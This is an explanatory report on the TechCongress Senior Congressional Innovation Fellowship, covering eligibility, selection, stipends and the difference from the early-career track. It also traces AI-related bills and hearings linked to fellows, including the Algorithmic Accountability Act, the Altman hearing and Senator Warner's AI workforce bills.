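# The TechCongress Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship

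## How the fellowship works and how it differs from the early-career track

The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship places experienced technologists in the United States Congress as full-time policy advisors for about a year. TechCongress, a nonpartisan nonprofit, chooses and pays the fellows, and a congressional office assigns their work. Travis Moore founded the organisation in 2015. According to TechCongress' *Our Team*, he had been legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), he recalled being "increasingly underwater" in that job as technology questions came up. He modelled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows, a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

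Most fellows work in either a Member office or a committee. A Member office is the personal staff of a single senator or representative and handles whatever that person must vote on or wants to take up. A committee covers one field, such as commerce or homeland security, and has its own staff, split by party into majority and minority. Committees hold hearings, run investigations and amend bills before the full chamber votes. Few staff in either have technical training. TechCongress' *Applications are open for our June 2023 Fellowship!* put the number of technologists at fewer than 20 among 3,500 legislative staff, though the notice was written to recruit applicants.

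### From two fellows to two tracks

The first class, in January 2016, had two fellows and a nine-month term. New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) describes the programme as an offshoot of that think tank's Open Technology Institute. One fellow, JC Cannon, had spent 16 years at Microsoft, 12 of them on online privacy. The other, John Costello, was a Navy veteran who researched Chinese defence and security. Cannon joined the Democratic staff of a House health subcommittee to work on the privacy of electronic health records, and Costello joined the Republican staff of a House information technology subcommittee to work on cybersecurity, according to TechCongress' *Meet the 2016 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. The even split between the parties became a standing aim, and for 2026 TechCongress set out to recruit ten fellows for Democratic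 offices and ten for Republican ones.

TechCongress added an early-career track in 2018 with one member, Katherine Pratt, whose title was Congressional Innovation Scholar. For the next four years, "Fellow" meant the experienced track and "Scholar" the junior one. Bannan interviewed Moore about the difference for *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021). Fellows then needed at least six years of professional experience, and some had more than 20, while Scholars generally had two to five. Moore called the programmes "identical in substance". The only differences were that Fellows stayed three months longer and earned more.

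"Senior" seems to have first appeared in a title on the early-career track. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2022 Fellows*, which introduced the first class to combine both tracks, listed two of the ten members as "Senior Congressional Innovation Scholar". The Social Science Research Council's *Join the Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2022) still advertised the old pair of names in August 2022. By 9 December, *Wanted* (2022), from the political site DemCast, listed a Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship for mid-career technologists and a Congressional Innovation Fellowship for those early in their careers. The present names therefore date from the autumn of 2022, give or take a few weeks.

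In an old biography, "Congressional Innovation Fellow" means an experienced technologist if the fellowship came before the change, and usually a junior one if it came after. TechCongress's list of past cohorts does not help much in telling them apart, because it lists the whole January 2022 class, including former Scholars, as "Fellows".

Since Moore's interview, TechCongress has also raised the minimum for the experienced track from six years to eight. In 2024, it replaced its January and June classes with a single class each January. TechCongress' *About TC* gives several reasons for the single class, including feedback from fellows and the growth of artificial intelligence.

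### Who can apply

A Senior Fellow needs at least eight years of work or postgraduate study. Under the rules in TechCongress' FAQ, *Application & Fellowship Resources*, the count begins after the undergraduate degree. It includes years spent on a master's or doctorate and veterans' years of full-time military service, but not internships.

TechCongress counts years spent on a PhD as experience, so someone with a five-year PhD and three years in industry has eight years and applies for the Senior Fellowship. With only two years in industry, the same person would have seven, which falls between the tracks because the Standard fellowship stops at six. TechCongress has an intermediate tier for such applicants. They tick both tracks on the form, the selection team decides which one fits, and they learn the decision during the interviews. Their stipend depends on "relative experience" and presumably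 falls between the two published rates.

TechCongress describes recent PhD graduates as early-career, but a two-year master's followed by a six-year doctorate adds up to eight years. Graduates who took that path fit both descriptions and would do well to ask before applying.

Applicants must be US citizens, unless they hold or qualify for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), the federal programme for some immigrants who came to the country as children. They don't need a security clearance, but committees whose work requires one may hesitate to host a fellow. Fellows must live in Washington and cannot work remotely. Applicants don't need government experience, and TechCongress says in *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* that it is "not looking for" it.

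TechCongress has broadened its definition of "technical" over the years. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan), the manager who runs recruitment recalls that the organisation at first looked for degrees or experience in science and engineering. It has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. For 2027 it hoped to find one or two fellows from climate and energy, government innovation, or the funding and conduct of science. Applicants do not need a computer science degree, but TechCongress wants professional experience of building or analysing technology, or of carrying out technology policy.

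### Selection

Applicants write an essay on their qualifications, an essay on their motivation and a memo on a question of technology policy. They also submit a résumé of at most two pages and contact details for two referees, who do not have to write letters. The résumé must omit the applicant's name, including from the file name, as well as any photograph or LinkedIn address. Applicants may list publications if they black out their own names.

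TechCongress' *Selection Timeline* sets out what happens next:

1. A technical panel reads the anonymised applications and scores each on motivation, qualifications and "technical translation", meaning the ability to explain technology to people who do not work with it. TechCongress's own selection team then picks the candidates to interview.
2. The first interview takes 20 minutes and covers motivation and translation again.
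3. The second takes 45 minutes, over Zoom. Candidates get a written guide before each interview.
4. TechCongress checks references, after warning the candidate.
5. It makes offers.

TechCongress says the whole process takes eight to ten weeks. In the latest round, however, applications closed on 25 June 2026 and TechCongress aimed to finalize the class in mid-November, about twenty weeks later. Twenty weeks is the safer estimate for applicants who would have to leave a job.

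Besides the three qualities the panel scores, the published criteria include potential for leadership in technology policy, professional achievement, interpersonal skill, commitment to a diverse field and a plan for using the year in one's career. Moore stressed the career plan in his conversation with Bannan. He also advised using stories and metaphors when translating technical ideas, such as comparing privacy online with privacy in the physical world.

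TechCongress does not ban the use of AI in applications. It says a machine-written application will struggle to stand out because every applicant can draw on the same language models and the same TechCongress website. Khan accepts that the tools can help with brainstorming and editing, particularly for the policy memo, but says their use is noticeable in answers to personal questions. The first review is anonymous, so reviewers rely mostly on those answers.

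The only application count comes from Moore, who said in January 2021 that TechCongress received 200 to 300 applications per cycle. That year's classes had six Fellows and ten Scholars, which would put the odds of getting in at 2 to 5 percent, a rough estimate based on an old number. *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* calls the 2025 recruitment the most competitive so far. Recruitment for January 2026 looks different. TechCongress aimed for up to 20 fellows and, for a limited period, took applications on a rolling basis without advertising them widely (*Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). Sixteen people started that January.

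### Orientation and the search for an office

Fellows begin with a three-week course on Congress, before they have an office to work in. It includes workshops on floor procedure, committee jurisdictions, memo writing, oversight letters and investigations, plus visits to universities, advocacy groups and technology companies. According to TechCongress, fellows in the 2026 course spent the first week mapping the groups that deal with Congress and learning how a bill becomes law. The second week covered writing memos and letters and planning a hearing, and former fellows explained legislation they had worked on. The course ended with a reception on Capitol Hill on 29 January for offices that might want a fellow.

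Fellows spend the next three weeks looking for a placement and do most of the work themselves. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have shown interest and uses its contacts to reach others, but the fellow decides which offices to pursue. The search can take longer than three weeks; in 2026 it took up February and March. The placement can also differ from what the fellow had planned. Victoria Houed, a 2020 fellow, told Roll Call that she had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

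The best outside look at this stage is Shorr (2018), *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned that year. Shorr interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes, all on the experienced track, and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. In seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow, the deciding factor was the Member's committee assignment, because the office wanted help with the committee's technology business. Some fellows had ended up in dysfunctional offices, and fellows urged TechCongress to give blunter advice about which offices to choose. Shorr acknowledges that the evaluation did not set out to probe for weaknesses, and the criticisms of TechCongress's own operation went into a separate, confidential report.

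TechCongress states that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement. This may well be true, but the claim appears next to an outdated total of 95 fellows. *Congressional Innovation Fellowships Accepting Applications for 2024 Class* (2023), a notice from the Computing Research Association (CRA), already gave the total as "over 95" in July 2023, and by mid-2026 Khan put it at nearly 140. The counts for the latest class also differ. TechCongress counted 16 fellows at orientation, but its April placement announcement, *Where They're Serving*, lists 15. One fellow may have withdrawn, or someone may have miscounted.

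### The work, and the rules that come with it

Once placed, a fellow reports to a senior member of the office's staff and does much the same work as other staff. The official duties include doing research, briefing Members, writing legislation, organising hearings and building coalitions with outside groups. Fellows also occasionally write and speak about their experience for TechCongress. They advise on policy and do not build software for the office.

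Shorr asked the ten early fellows which of these tools they had used. Seven had worked on letters from Members to agencies or companies, six on hearings, five on meetings with visitors to the office, and only two on bills. Letters are quick to learn and can get a result within weeks, whereas a bill may well take longer than the fellowship. Meetings suited technologists especially well because they could tell when a lobbyist's technical claims were unsound. Fellows and supervisors agreed that a newcomer could take on real responsibility within two months. One fellow with a policy background credited success to being "an activist more than a technologist", and argued that breaking a problem into manageable pieces mattered more than deep expertise.

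Ten people from the programme's first years are a small sample, but TechCongress itself now tells applicants that passing a bill during a fellowship is rare. It prefers to judge fellows by what they learn and whether they know where they want to go next.

Every fellow signs a statement that they have no conflict of interest. TechCongress defines a conflict as an interest that would significantly impair the fellow's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. The definition covers past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, as well as board seats, consultancies, other sources of financial support, and the finances of a partner or dependants. The requirement is likely to affect senior applicants more than early-career ones, because they may have spent a decade acquiring shares and advisory roles.

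Congress's ethics rules also apply to fellows. TechCongress lists the House code of conduct, the House limits on gifts and on payment for speeches, articles and appearances, and the federal statute against soliciting gifts. Fellows in the Senate follow the Senate's rules. The government may require a fellow to file a financial disclosure statement.

### The two tracks side by side

The terms below are for the class that starts in January 2027. They come from TechCongress's page on the Senior Fellowship and its page on the Standard Fellowship, *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. America's Future's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026), a job posting that covers both tracks, lists the same stipends and dates.

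| | Senior Fellowship | Standard fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Eight or more years of work or postgraduate study | Two to six years, or a recent master's or PhD |
| Months of service | Twelve (January to December 2027) | Ten (January to October 2027) |
| Optional paid extension | One month | Two weeks |
| Stipend, 2027 | $100,600 a year | $78,000 a year pro rata ($6,500 a month) |
| Stipend, 2026 | $96,750 a year | $73,500 a year pro rata ($6,125 a month) |
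| Benefits | Up to $425 a month for health insurance; up to $2,000 each for relocation, first-month housing and travel; $500 for clothing; up to three sessions with a career coach | The same |
| Duties | Research, briefing, legislation, hearings, investigations, coalition work | The same |

TechCongress sometimes gives the terms as 13 and 11 months. These figures include the extensions, and the one for the Standard fellowship is rounded up by two weeks. The extra month on the senior track is for writing about the year and looking for a job.

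The gap in total pay is wider than the annual figures suggest because the Senior Fellowship's basic term is two months longer. A Senior Fellow gets about $8,400 a month, some 29 percent more than a Standard fellow, and receives $100,600 over the basic term, compared with $65,000. The longer term also makes a proportionally larger difference to time in an office, since orientation and the placement search take about six weeks on either track. That leaves a Senior Fellow roughly ten and a half months in an office and a Standard fellow eight and a half.

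The terms don't make the Senior Fellow's job itself more senior. TechCongress's page for the senior track gives a chief of staff as an example of someone a fellow might report to, while the Standard page gives a legislative director. The joint posting, however, gives a legislative director as the example for all fellows. Moore's description from 2021 still holds, and how much responsibility a fellow gets depends on the office.

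Applications for January 2027 have closed. The next round, for fellowships that begin in January 2028, opens in summer 2027.

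## AI bills and a hearing that earlier fellows worked on

The AI bill with the clearest link to a mid-career fellow is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. It would have made large companies test the software they use to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced it in February 2022. B Cavello, from TechCongress's 2021 class, had worked on algorithmic accountability in Wyden's office the year before.

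### Cavello's role

Cavello has an economics degree. According to TechCongress' *b Cavello*, the fellow's last job before Congress was at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings groups together to discuss the technology's future. Cavello led work there on how AI would affect jobs and the economy, and had also worked in IBM's AI division, the Watson Group, and for the company behind Exploding Kittens, a crowdfunded card game. In Wyden's office, Cavello worked on privacy, labour and disability rights as well as algorithmic accountability.

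Published descriptions of Cavello's part in the bill are modest. Cavello now directs work on emerging technologies at Aspen Digital, and the staff biography there, Aspen Institute's *B Cavello*, uses the word "advised" for the work with Wyden on algorithmic accountability. TechCongress calls it a legislative effort that Cavello "supported". Neither organisation credits Cavello with drafting the bill, though both have reason to describe the work generously. Cavello was therefore probably one of several people involved, but the modest wording may only reflect Capitol Hill's habit of giving the Member the credit.

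In January 2026, Cavello taught the case to TechCongress's new fellows over Zoom. That same week, Lacey Strahm, a 2022 fellow with the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, taught a session on national data privacy. Cavello also wrote a post about the bill in September 2023, "Why I'm (still) hyped about the Algorithmic Accountability Act". An older post by Cavello, "TechCongress 2021 application answers", may be more useful to applicants.

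### What the 2022 bill would have required

Whether the bill applies depends first on whether a company is making a "critical decision", meaning one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's life in education, employment, utilities, family planning, finance, health care, housing or legal services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could add other fields. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, the House sponsor, gave college admission, health care and housing as examples in her office's *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The software's output must serve as a basis for the decision, but the software need not use machine learning, and a person may still make the final choice.

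The bill also limits coverage to companies that have average annual revenue above $50 million, are worth more than $250 million, or use identifying data on more than a million people, households or devices in such systems. For suppliers, the thresholds are $5 million in revenue or $25 million in value. If a landlord with revenue of $60 million screened tenants with software from a firm with revenue of $6 million, both would have to assess the software. The bill does not cover government agencies because the FTC has no authority over them.

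An impact assessment would have to cover these points, as far as possible:

- how the company made the decision before, and what the new system is meant to improve;
- how accurate the system is, and whether it works less well for people of a particular race, sex, age or disability;
- the risks to privacy and security, and where the data came from;
- what the company tells consumers about the system, and whether they can opt out of it or contest a result;
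- the harms the system is likely to cause, and how the company could reduce them.

The company would also have to consult people the system affects and keep testing after launch. A company that found a likely harm would have to try to remove or reduce it, though the bill does not ban any system outright. A company that could not complete part of the assessment would have to record why.

The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC only a summary, once before a new system goes into use and again each year afterwards. The FTC would publish an annual report on trends and run a public repository where people could look up which decisions companies had automated.

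The FTC would have gained a new Bureau of Technology to handle all this. *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Hendrix, 2022) described the bureau as multidisciplinary. *US lawmakers propose Algorithmic Accountability Act*, a news brief from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, put the number of new staff at 75. The sponsors' one-page summary gave 50, perhaps because it left out 25 posts in the FTC's existing enforcement division. The bill left much of the detail to regulations, which the FTC would have had two years to write.

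### Four attempts to pass it

Wyden, Clarke and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey first introduced the bill in 2019. That version covered companies with revenue above $50 million a year, organisations with data on at least a million people or devices, and data brokers, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI* (2019) explains that the FTC would have had to require studies of automated decision systems and of data protection. Companies could have decided whether to publish the results. The bill never got out of committee.

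The sponsors consulted experts and advocacy groups before reintroducing the bill, according to Tech Brew's *The Algorithmic Accountability Act is back* (2022). The revision made it clearer which algorithms and companies the bill covered, which *The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the Future of Algorithmic Regulation* (2022) lists among the main improvements. It also added the summaries for the FTC, the public repository and the Bureau of Technology. Any drafting Cavello did would have gone into this revision, since the 2019 version came out two years before the fellowship.

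In *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Mökander, Juneja and Watson (2022) compared the US bill with the EU's Act, which was then also a proposal. They thought the US bill could be improved, but that the US and the EU could learn from each other. The EU's Act became law in 2024.

ProPublica's *H.R.6580* lists 38 House cosponsors for the American bill, all Democrats, and no major action after it was referred to a subcommittee on 4 February 2022, the day after Clarke introduced it. Democrats controlled both chambers at the time, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain why the bill stalled.

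The three sponsors reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act on 21 September 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a far more prominent subject in Congress. In *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Sen. Ron Wyden's office, they stressed that the bill would cover generative AI when companies used it for critical decisions. The basic design stayed the same. Akin Gump's *Democratic Lawmakers Reintroduce Bicameral Algorithmic Accountability Bill* (2023) lists it as S. 2892 in the Senate and H.R. 5628 in the House.

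Wyden introduced the latest version, S. 2164, on 25 June 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2164*, a tracker's summary, lists seven cosponsors and describes much the same scheme, in which companies with revenue above $50 million would test their systems for bias, privacy risk and accuracy, and report to the FTC before and after a system went live. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the same day, and it was still there in June 2026. Another tracker, WTFVote's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, also lists the referral as the latest action. Unless the bill passes first, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to introduce it a fifth time.

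### The hearing with Sam Altman

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*). Altman's testimony made news because he asked for regulation. He told the senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI systems (O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*).

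TechCongress puts "helping organize" this hearing at the top of its list of fellows' achievements but does not name the fellow, and its list of placements does not make clear who it was. The January 2023 fellows were in their offices by May, but none worked for the Judiciary Committee, and the June 2023 class had not yet begun. The nearest match is Divya Goel, from the June 2022 class, who joined the majority staff of the committee's antitrust subcommittee. But that is a different panel, and Goel's fellowship may have ended by then. The person could also have been a former fellow with a permanent job, because TechCongress's list of achievements includes work "on and off the Hill".

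The track is just as uncertain, because the placement list does not separate the two tracks for the 2022 and 2023 classes. The Altman hearing may therefore have nothing to do with the Senior Fellowship.

Staff do most of the work of organising a hearing, which usually takes weeks. They agree on the subject and date with the chair, then find witnesses, some at the minority's request. They collect written testimony, write a background memo, and draft an opening statement and questions for the chair. Afterwards they send the witnesses any questions that senators did not have time to ask. A technologist can help most with choosing witnesses and writing questions, because a factual error or vague wording makes a question easier to evade. TechCongress considers hearing planning one of the most essential parts of its orientation. In 2026 it brought in Anna Lenhart, a 2020 fellow with the House antitrust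 subcommittee, to explain how oversight hearings work.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the Altman hearing with a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. TechCongress does not say that its fellow worked on the recording, though an office with a technologist might well give that person such a task.

Senator Josh Hawley's office loosely described him as co-chairing the hearing in its announcement, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023). He was the subcommittee's ranking member, meaning its senior member from the minority party.

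### Why it is hard to credit a fellow

Only a Member can introduce a bill, and the Member's name goes on it, but other people help write it. A staffer drafts the policy, colleagues in the cosponsors' offices ask for changes, and lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn the result into statutory language. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had three lead sponsors in two chambers, who also consulted outside experts.

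Wyden's office had other technical help, including Christopher Soghoian, a 2017 fellow it had hired as permanent staff. Maia Hamin, from the January 2022 class, and Sophie Song, from the January 2023 class, joined the office after Cavello, and Ro Encarnacion went to Clarke's office in 2022. Any of them could have worked on some version of the bill. TechCongress also reminds offices in *How to host a fellow* that, under ethics rules, a fellow should not replace a full-time employee. A permanent staffer will therefore usually share responsibility for a fellow's work.

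Offices also have little reason to name their fellows. One fellow told Shorr, for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, that success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for". A supervisor said a good way to contribute was to raise the Member's profile in the media.

TechCongress has an incentive to do the opposite, and Moore's own accounts differ in whom they credit. In January 2021, he told Bannan that two fellows had created a version of TechCongress for the Department of Defense. Three months later, TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) credited what is apparently the same programme to Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen, who had put it in the 2020 defence authorization bill. Both accounts may be fair, since Cotton hosted a fellow in 2019 and a fellow can suggest an idea that a senator then gets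 into law.

Moore also told Bannan that a fellow, presumably Victoria Houed, who worked for Speaker Nancy Pelosi, had "authored" billions of dollars in broadband funding in a pandemic relief bill. In a later profile, TechCongress described Houed as "supporting" the relief legislation, which included $7 billion for internet access, and Houed recalled being "in the room when that happened". That seems a more likely role for a fellow on a bill of that size.

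At least one claim in that interview was wrong. Moore said a fellow had organised the first congressional hearing on facial recognition, but the subcommittee that later questioned Altman had held one in July 2012, three years before TechCongress existed.

These examples are a reason to read the verbs in TechCongress's list of achievements closely. It says fellows "helped" draft a House report on technology monopolies, but that they "managed" the investigation into Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations and "drove" the enactment of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from Xinjiang in China. TechCongress also says fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It does not name these fellows, so an outsider cannot easily ask their offices what they did.

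These achievements are consistent with TechCongress's warning that fellows rarely pass bills, since a handful of fellows could have helped with bills that became law while the rest did not. The warning is a better guide for applicants than the list of achievements, which includes only the best results from about ten years. Even the two cases that TechCongress taught in 2026 as examples of the fellowship "at its peak" involved bills that failed. Congress did not pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the national privacy bill it considered in 2022 died without a floor vote.

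TechCongress prefers to measure success by what a fellow learns. That is a sensible standard for a one-year job, especially in Congress, where a bill can fail three times and come back a fourth. But only the fellow can really judge whether it has been met, and hiring is easier to check. Shorr reported in 2018 that TechCongress saw it as the clearest success when an office kept its fellow as permanent staff, which had happened twice by then. TechCongress now says that 35 fellows have become full-time congressional staff, including five from the 2025 class.

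The results of a fellow's oversight work can also be easier for an outsider to trace than the fellow's share in a bill. Crystal Grant, an early-career fellow with Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2020, worked on three bills that nobody introduced. Grant had expected this because Democrats were in the minority and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and had therefore chosen Warren's oversight team. Grant's research there included the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and, by Grant's account, led the agency to correct its figures for the risk of people of color dying from COVID-19.

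## AI work of the senior fellows of 2024 and 2026

TechCongress placed fifteen fellows in 2026 and marked seven of them as senior. The portfolios below come from its April placement announcement, and the backgrounds come from its page of short biographies, *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

| Senior Fellow | Office | Portfolio | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Straka | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) | AI and the future of work; government performance; AI tools for staff | Ten years in user research and product strategy, including for federal health and housing agencies |
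| Hope Mango | House Select Committee on China, majority staff | AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, robotics | Former Army officer; weapons analyst at Johns Hopkins' Applied Physics Laboratory |
| Katherine Jin | Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat, New York) | Data centres, AI regulation and ethics, automation and work, privacy | Co-founder of a biotech company; technical policy advisor to a New York state senator |
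| Kent Keil | Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) | AI, data, quantum technology, workforce | Marine Corps veteran; AI strategy and cybersecurity |
| Indri Adisoemarta | Rep. Doris Matsui (Democrat, California) | Energy, environment, technology | Data scientist; semiconductor models at Intel, climate risk models at UC Berkeley |
| La Chiara Landrum | House Appropriations Committee | Tracking of public committee proceedings; committee modernisation | Data scientist, including at the Air Force Research Laboratory |
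| Daniel Reichert | Sen. Ron Wyden (Democrat, Oregon) | Privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection | Cryptography architect at LinkedIn |

The biographies also help explain why there were 16 fellows at orientation but 15 in offices. They include a sixteenth person, Chris Pisani, who had supported senior leaders at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, but give no office for him. It is likely that TechCongress counted correctly and that Pisani did not take up a placement.

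Only four of the seven portfolios mention AI. The 2026 fellows were still interviewing with offices in February and March, so they could not have contributed to an office's work in 2025 or January 2026, and could have contributed little in early spring.

### Straka and Warner's bills on AI and jobs

Warner's office has the fullest public record of work on a senior fellow's subject. On 30 April 2026, Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced the Workforce Transparency Act to collect figures on how people use AI at work. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the text of the bill, says policymakers and employers lack timely, standardised information on AI use at work. AI companies can see much of this information in their own usage records.

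Under the bill, companies that offer general-purpose AI systems could send statistics to the Department of Labor. So could businesses and public bodies that use such systems under a negotiated contract. The statistics would show how much people used AI for tasks such as writing, coding or translation, and how that use changed over time, with breakdowns by region and adult age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, and a first submission could go back two years. The department would combine the submissions in a public database that did not identify any contributor, and would report to Congress every year. It would have 180 days to issue guidance and regulations.

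Companies would not have to take part. The department could sue only participants that knowingly and wilfully misrepresented their data, and no federal agency could hold it against a company that it did not participate. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) loosely describes this last protection as a ban on adverse inferences from a company's "participation", but the bill protects only companies that decline to take part.

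The bigger limitation is that the data would show how people use AI but not how it affects jobs. Researchers might learn that people in Virginia were using AI for more coding, but not whether their employers had hired fewer programmers. The bill bars participants from submitting performance data on particular employers, and none of the categories it lists covers hiring, wages or layoffs. The closest provision is a working group that would try to improve public data on age and occupation, to show how AI affects entry-level workers.

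Voluntary reporting could also produce an unrepresentative sample, though that risk may be lower than usual here. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), and their systems account for much of the country's AI use.

The bill's supporters differ on how AI is affecting jobs. According to the bill's findings, AI is mostly changing tasks and skills rather than eliminating whole occupations. Experts expressed the same view in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also backed the bill, said that more than 100,000 Americans had already lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs, and called the bill a first step.

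Other bills would get closer to measuring job losses. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) announced a bill from Warner and Josh Hawley that would make major companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI. The AI DATA Act, from Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young, would add questions about AI to federal surveys, including a quarterly Census Bureau survey of businesses for ten years, so it would not depend on AI companies volunteering their records.

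The Senate referred the Workforce Transparency Act to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Warner introduced it. On 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

TechCongress says only that Straka works on "AI and the future of work". Neither Warner's announcement of the bill nor the summary names a fellow. Warner's office had announced the layoffs bill in November 2025, before Straka came to Washington, and by 30 April he had been there for three months at most. He may have helped to finish the Workforce Transparency Act, but the idea for it probably predates his arrival.

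Warner and Rounds introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would set up a commission to recommend responses to AI's economic effects, on 11 March, while fellows were still finding placements. Microsoft thanked both senators for the bill in a statement published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Both senators hosted a 2026 Senior Fellow whose portfolio included the workforce, so the two fellows, Straka and Keil, may well have dealt with each other on the bill later.

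Straka is more likely to have influenced the bills that Warner announced on 21 July. One would limit bonus depreciation for AI data centres. This tax rule lets companies deduct much of the cost of equipment at once. The extra revenue would go into a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep or redeploy workers, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The only basis for this inference about Straka is timing, since he or she had been in the office for at least three months when Warner announced the bills, long enough to work on one from the start.

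Barnabi reported in *Sen. Mark Warner warns federal leaders to collect data on AI use* that Warner also wrote to 23 department and agency heads to ask how they decide whether to adopt AI. The letters fit the "government performance" part of Straka's portfolio, though they may predate him.

The rest of Straka's work is unusual for a fellow because it concerns the office's own software. TechCongress says he is supporting the development of "AI-augmented workflows" to help staff research, track and process information. As a user researcher, he is well suited to this job and may have more say over it than over a senator's bill, but the results will probably stay inside the office.

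### Mango and the House China committee

Mango's committee covers strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. It can investigate, hold hearings and publish reports, but it cannot send bills to the House floor. Any influence Mango had on legislation would therefore have come through the committee's findings or through Members who introduced their own bills.

On 16 April 2026, the committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness was Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he set out to explain how China acquires advanced American AI technology, both legally and illegally.

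In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, apparently for the same hearing, Representative John Moolenaar described how two alleged smugglers had used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels from servers. They put the labels on fake server boxes so that US enforcement officers would think the chips were still in Southeast Asia when they were already in China. He also announced a committee report, published that morning, on China's dependence on the United States and its allies for every part of the technology behind AI, including the machines that make advanced chips.

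A fellow with Mango's portfolio could be useful on export controls, because how well they work is partly a technical question. *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, an account of a hearing on the same subject by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. Chan said the controls were "not a panacea" but had bought time, while China tried to build every part of a chip industry for itself. Staff who advise on the controls need to know which of those parts are hardest to replace.

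The hearing took place eleven weeks after orientation ended, so Mango had been with the committee for between two and ten weeks. That was enough time to help with questions or a briefing memo, but probably not to do much of the research for the report. Akash Wasil, a 2025 fellow, had covered AI, semiconductors and export controls for the same majority staff. If a fellow contributed to the report, it could have been Mango, Wasil or both. TechCongress's announcement of the 2025 placements does not list the fellows' tracks, so it does not show whether Wasil was a Senior Fellow.

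Moolenaar's own AI bills date from 2025, too early for Mango to have worked on them. The GAIN AI Act would bar chip exporters from selling advanced AI chips to countries of concern unless they first certify that American buyers had priority. The No Adversarial AI Act would keep AI from foreign adversaries out of federal agencies. In August 2026, Steptoe listed the status of both bills as introduced.

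### Jin and the data centre moratorium

Data centres are the first item in Jin's portfolio, and Ocasio-Cortez took one of the strongest positions on them in Congress. She and Senator Bernie Sanders sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed certain safeguards. According to Steptoe's summary, these safeguards would have to make the government review AI products before release and give workers a share of the economic gains. New data centres would need local approval and could not raise consumers' energy costs, harm the environment or receive subsidies. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable policies.

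Warner had "blasted" the proposal, according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’*. His July bill instead uses the tax treatment of data centres to pay for retraining. Two Senior Fellows from the same class, both covering AI and the future of work for Democrats, worked for opposing sides. This is normal for the fellowship, since fellows work to advance the position of the office they join.

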